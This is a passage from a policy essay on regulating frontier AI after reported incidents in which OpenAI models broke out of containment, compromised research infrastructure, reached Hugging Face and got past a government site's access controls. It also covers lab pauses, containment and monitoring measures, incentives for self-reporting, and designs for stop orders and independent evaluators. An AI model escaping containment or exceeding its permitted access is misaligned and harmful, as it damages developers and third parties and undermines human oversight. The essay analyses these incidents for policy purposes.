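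OpenAI then added two independent barriers between its research computers and the internet. It now trains frontier models offline and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher did not build in an off switch. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Some of these measures require extra computing. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitored.

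Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

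Outside forecasters were less impressed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported that the group's forecasting model gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress happens anyway. The group expected more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model to develop the next. Doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures depend on a speculative model, but it seems plausible that the 14-day wait would have the larger effect.

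### Do voluntary pauses weaken the case for enforcement?

OpenAI's response involved deeper changes than any response in the data protection record. The company stopped training its best models and rebuilt its research systems, though no one had ordered it to.

Self-interest is one explanation. A privacy violation mostly harms strangers, whereas a model that breaks out of its test environment attacks its developer first. The July models had compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face. Sam Altman called it the first security breach that had affected him "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Self-interest should be a weaker motive when the danger falls entirely on outsiders, such as when a model helps a customer plan an attack.

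Public pressure was strong too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects OpenAI's interest in slowing down with resignations, warnings from former researchers and the company's own disclosures. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A research pause might free some of that power for customers, but there is no evidence that this was a reason for pausing.

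The effect of expected regulation is harder to assess. OpenAI had reason to look responsible to the Commission and the FTC, but it first paused work immediately after the break-in, before the Commission's new powers took effect. Regulation may explain what the companies published afterwards better than it explains the first pause.

The September escape is good evidence against relying on voluntary action alone. OpenAI had paused, strengthened its containment and resumed some of its work, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient. OpenAI decided when its fixes were good enough, and no outsider could require another review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of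 ad hoc decisions.

The companies themselves don't claim that voluntary action is enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Companies have supported regulation before and then lobbied over the details, so these statements don't commit them to accepting any particular bill. But a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage.

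### Does punishing disclosed incidents discourage reporting?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, and by December both faced a long FTC demand for documents and the prospect of formal EU proceedings. A competitor that had hidden a similar escape would face neither. Punishing the two companies could lead the whole industry to hide such incidents. But if disclosure always ends the matter, a developer can run careless tests and face no consequence beyond publishing a candid blog post.

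So far the investigations don't seem to have silenced OpenAI. It disclosed the September escape within a week, while the FTC's inquiry was already under way. According to 日本時事新聞, it has also published a case in which a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Still, neither regulator had punished anyone, and a large fine could change the lawyers' advice.

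Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how to avoid the dilemma in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let S be the penalty for an incident that the regulator discovers, p the chance of discovery, and R the penalty for one that the company reports. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

R < p × S

For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. If an unreported incident has a one in ten chance of being discovered, staying silent costs the developer €30 million on average. If the regulator imposes the full €300 million on developers that report, the developer will keep quiet. If it imposes no fine, the developer will report but have little financial reason to prevent the next incident. With a €25 million fine, the developer still does better by reporting, and a careless test costs it almost as much as the €30 million it would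 expect to lose by staying silent.

Regulators don't know p, and a company that reports may also face lawsuits and bad press, so R should probably be well below the limit. Whistleblowers and outside inspectors raise p, so the regulator can set a higher R without discouraging companies from reporting.

Evidence from pollution control supports the idea that companies need some threat of enforcement to be candid. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct their own violations, but it can still collect whatever money they saved by breaking the law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), a study of the program, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the regulator had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them.

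### What aviation does differently

Aviation has the best-known system of protected reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, controllers and mechanics on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA first ran the program itself for about a year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so it handed the reports over to NASA.

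A neutral body could receive AI incident reports as NASA receives reports from pilots, and engineers would probably tell it things that they would not tell the Commission. But the comparison is weaker in other respects. NASA receives so many reports that it can hide who sent them and still spot patterns, whereas there are so few frontier developers that most readers could guess the company from the details. Pilots also report their own slips, while the decision to run a risky test usually belongs to a company that expects to profit from it. The FAA is lenient toward pilots who report, but it also certifies aircraft and can ground them, and AI developers don't yet face such strict rules. Similar leniency might not cover an AI agent that hacks another company anyway, because the aviation scheme excludes crimes.

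The FAA's separate program for companies shows how protection from a penalty can turn, in practice, into permission to continue a violation. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying for more than a week. After agency inspectors blew the whistle, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

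### Cooperation first, or early orders?

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes perhaps the best argument for cooperation. It argues that nobody yet understands the risks of frontier AI well, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A detailed rule written now could lock in a bad test. The paper therefore recommends starting with broad but mandatory principles, having regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. OpenAI's safeguards fit this argument, because a regulator writing rules in June 2026 would probably not have thought to require a 35-second halt.

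*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) explains why this can't mean waiting for proof of harm. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly to other people. All three problems make a late order less useful than an early one.

Lifland goes further and supports a government power to block both releases and internal training. He expects "many huge problems" with it, but trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He would also rather cap the computing power that developers spend on AI research than block models that cross a capability threshold, since regulators can't yet reliably judge which models are safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also wants the government to have this blocking power. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable,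 partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and proposes five elements for legislation, including mandatory testing and limits on using AI to build its successors (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

These positions all include binding duties, so they are closer than the usual argument about regulation suggests. They mostly disagree about who should decide when the evidence is unclear. Cooperation seems better for finding out which safeguards work. But when a model has just escaped containment and nobody knows why, the developer should not decide alone whether to restart it.

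### Four designs

An interim stop order could cover one activity, such as testing a model's hacking skills on computers with a network connection, and lapse after a few weeks unless the regulator renewed it. In September it would have added nothing to the initial stop, because OpenAI stopped within hours. It would have mattered earlier, when OpenAI was deciding whether to resume work after the July break-in. The regulator could have published conditions for restarting, as the Garante did for ChatGPT, and required an outside team to try to break the new containment. That team might also have missed the DNS flaw, but its test would have been independent of OpenAI.

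The large advantage of such an order over the Italian suspension is that ChatGPT's users would keep the service, so the regulator would face less pressure to give way. But a government could use secret safety findings to punish a developer it dislikes. Publishing the reasons for an order and holding a court hearing within days would reduce this risk, although Lifland is probably right that contested judgments are unavoidable.

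Outsiders can't see when containment fails, a problem that independent testing addresses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own reports on the July break-in. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. OpenAI has backed two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

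Evaluators' access is less useful if a bad report has no consequences. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. A developer can also withdraw access from evaluators it has invited in if they annoy it. A law should give evaluators the right to report directly to the regulator. Given what happened with auditors in Gujarat, it should also have someone other than the developer choose and pay them.

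Protection for prompt reporting could combine the American pollution and aviation rules. A developer that told the regulator within, say, 72 hours would avoid most of the fine if the violation was not deliberate and the developer preserved the evidence and fixed the fault. It would still give up any gain from the violation. The protection should not cover stop orders, or the regulator would repeat the FAA's mistake with Southwest. Nor should it prevent victims such as Hugging Face from suing. A second incident with the same cause should get much less leniency. OpenAI's two escapes took different routes, so the September one might still have qualified for full protection.

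Stop orders, testing and leniency all depend on what the developer tells the regulator, so penalties for false statements would make them more reliable. These penalties work best for precise claims. An inspector can order a drill and check whether OpenAI's models stop within 35 seconds, but can hardly disprove a statement that the company takes containment seriously. If the law punished only false claims, developers would make vaguer ones, so it would also have to specify which figures they must report. Engineers will sometimes get these figures wrong in good faith, and a developer that corrects a mistake promptly should pay little or nothing. The heavy penalties should be for companies that knew the answer was false or deliberately avoided finding out.
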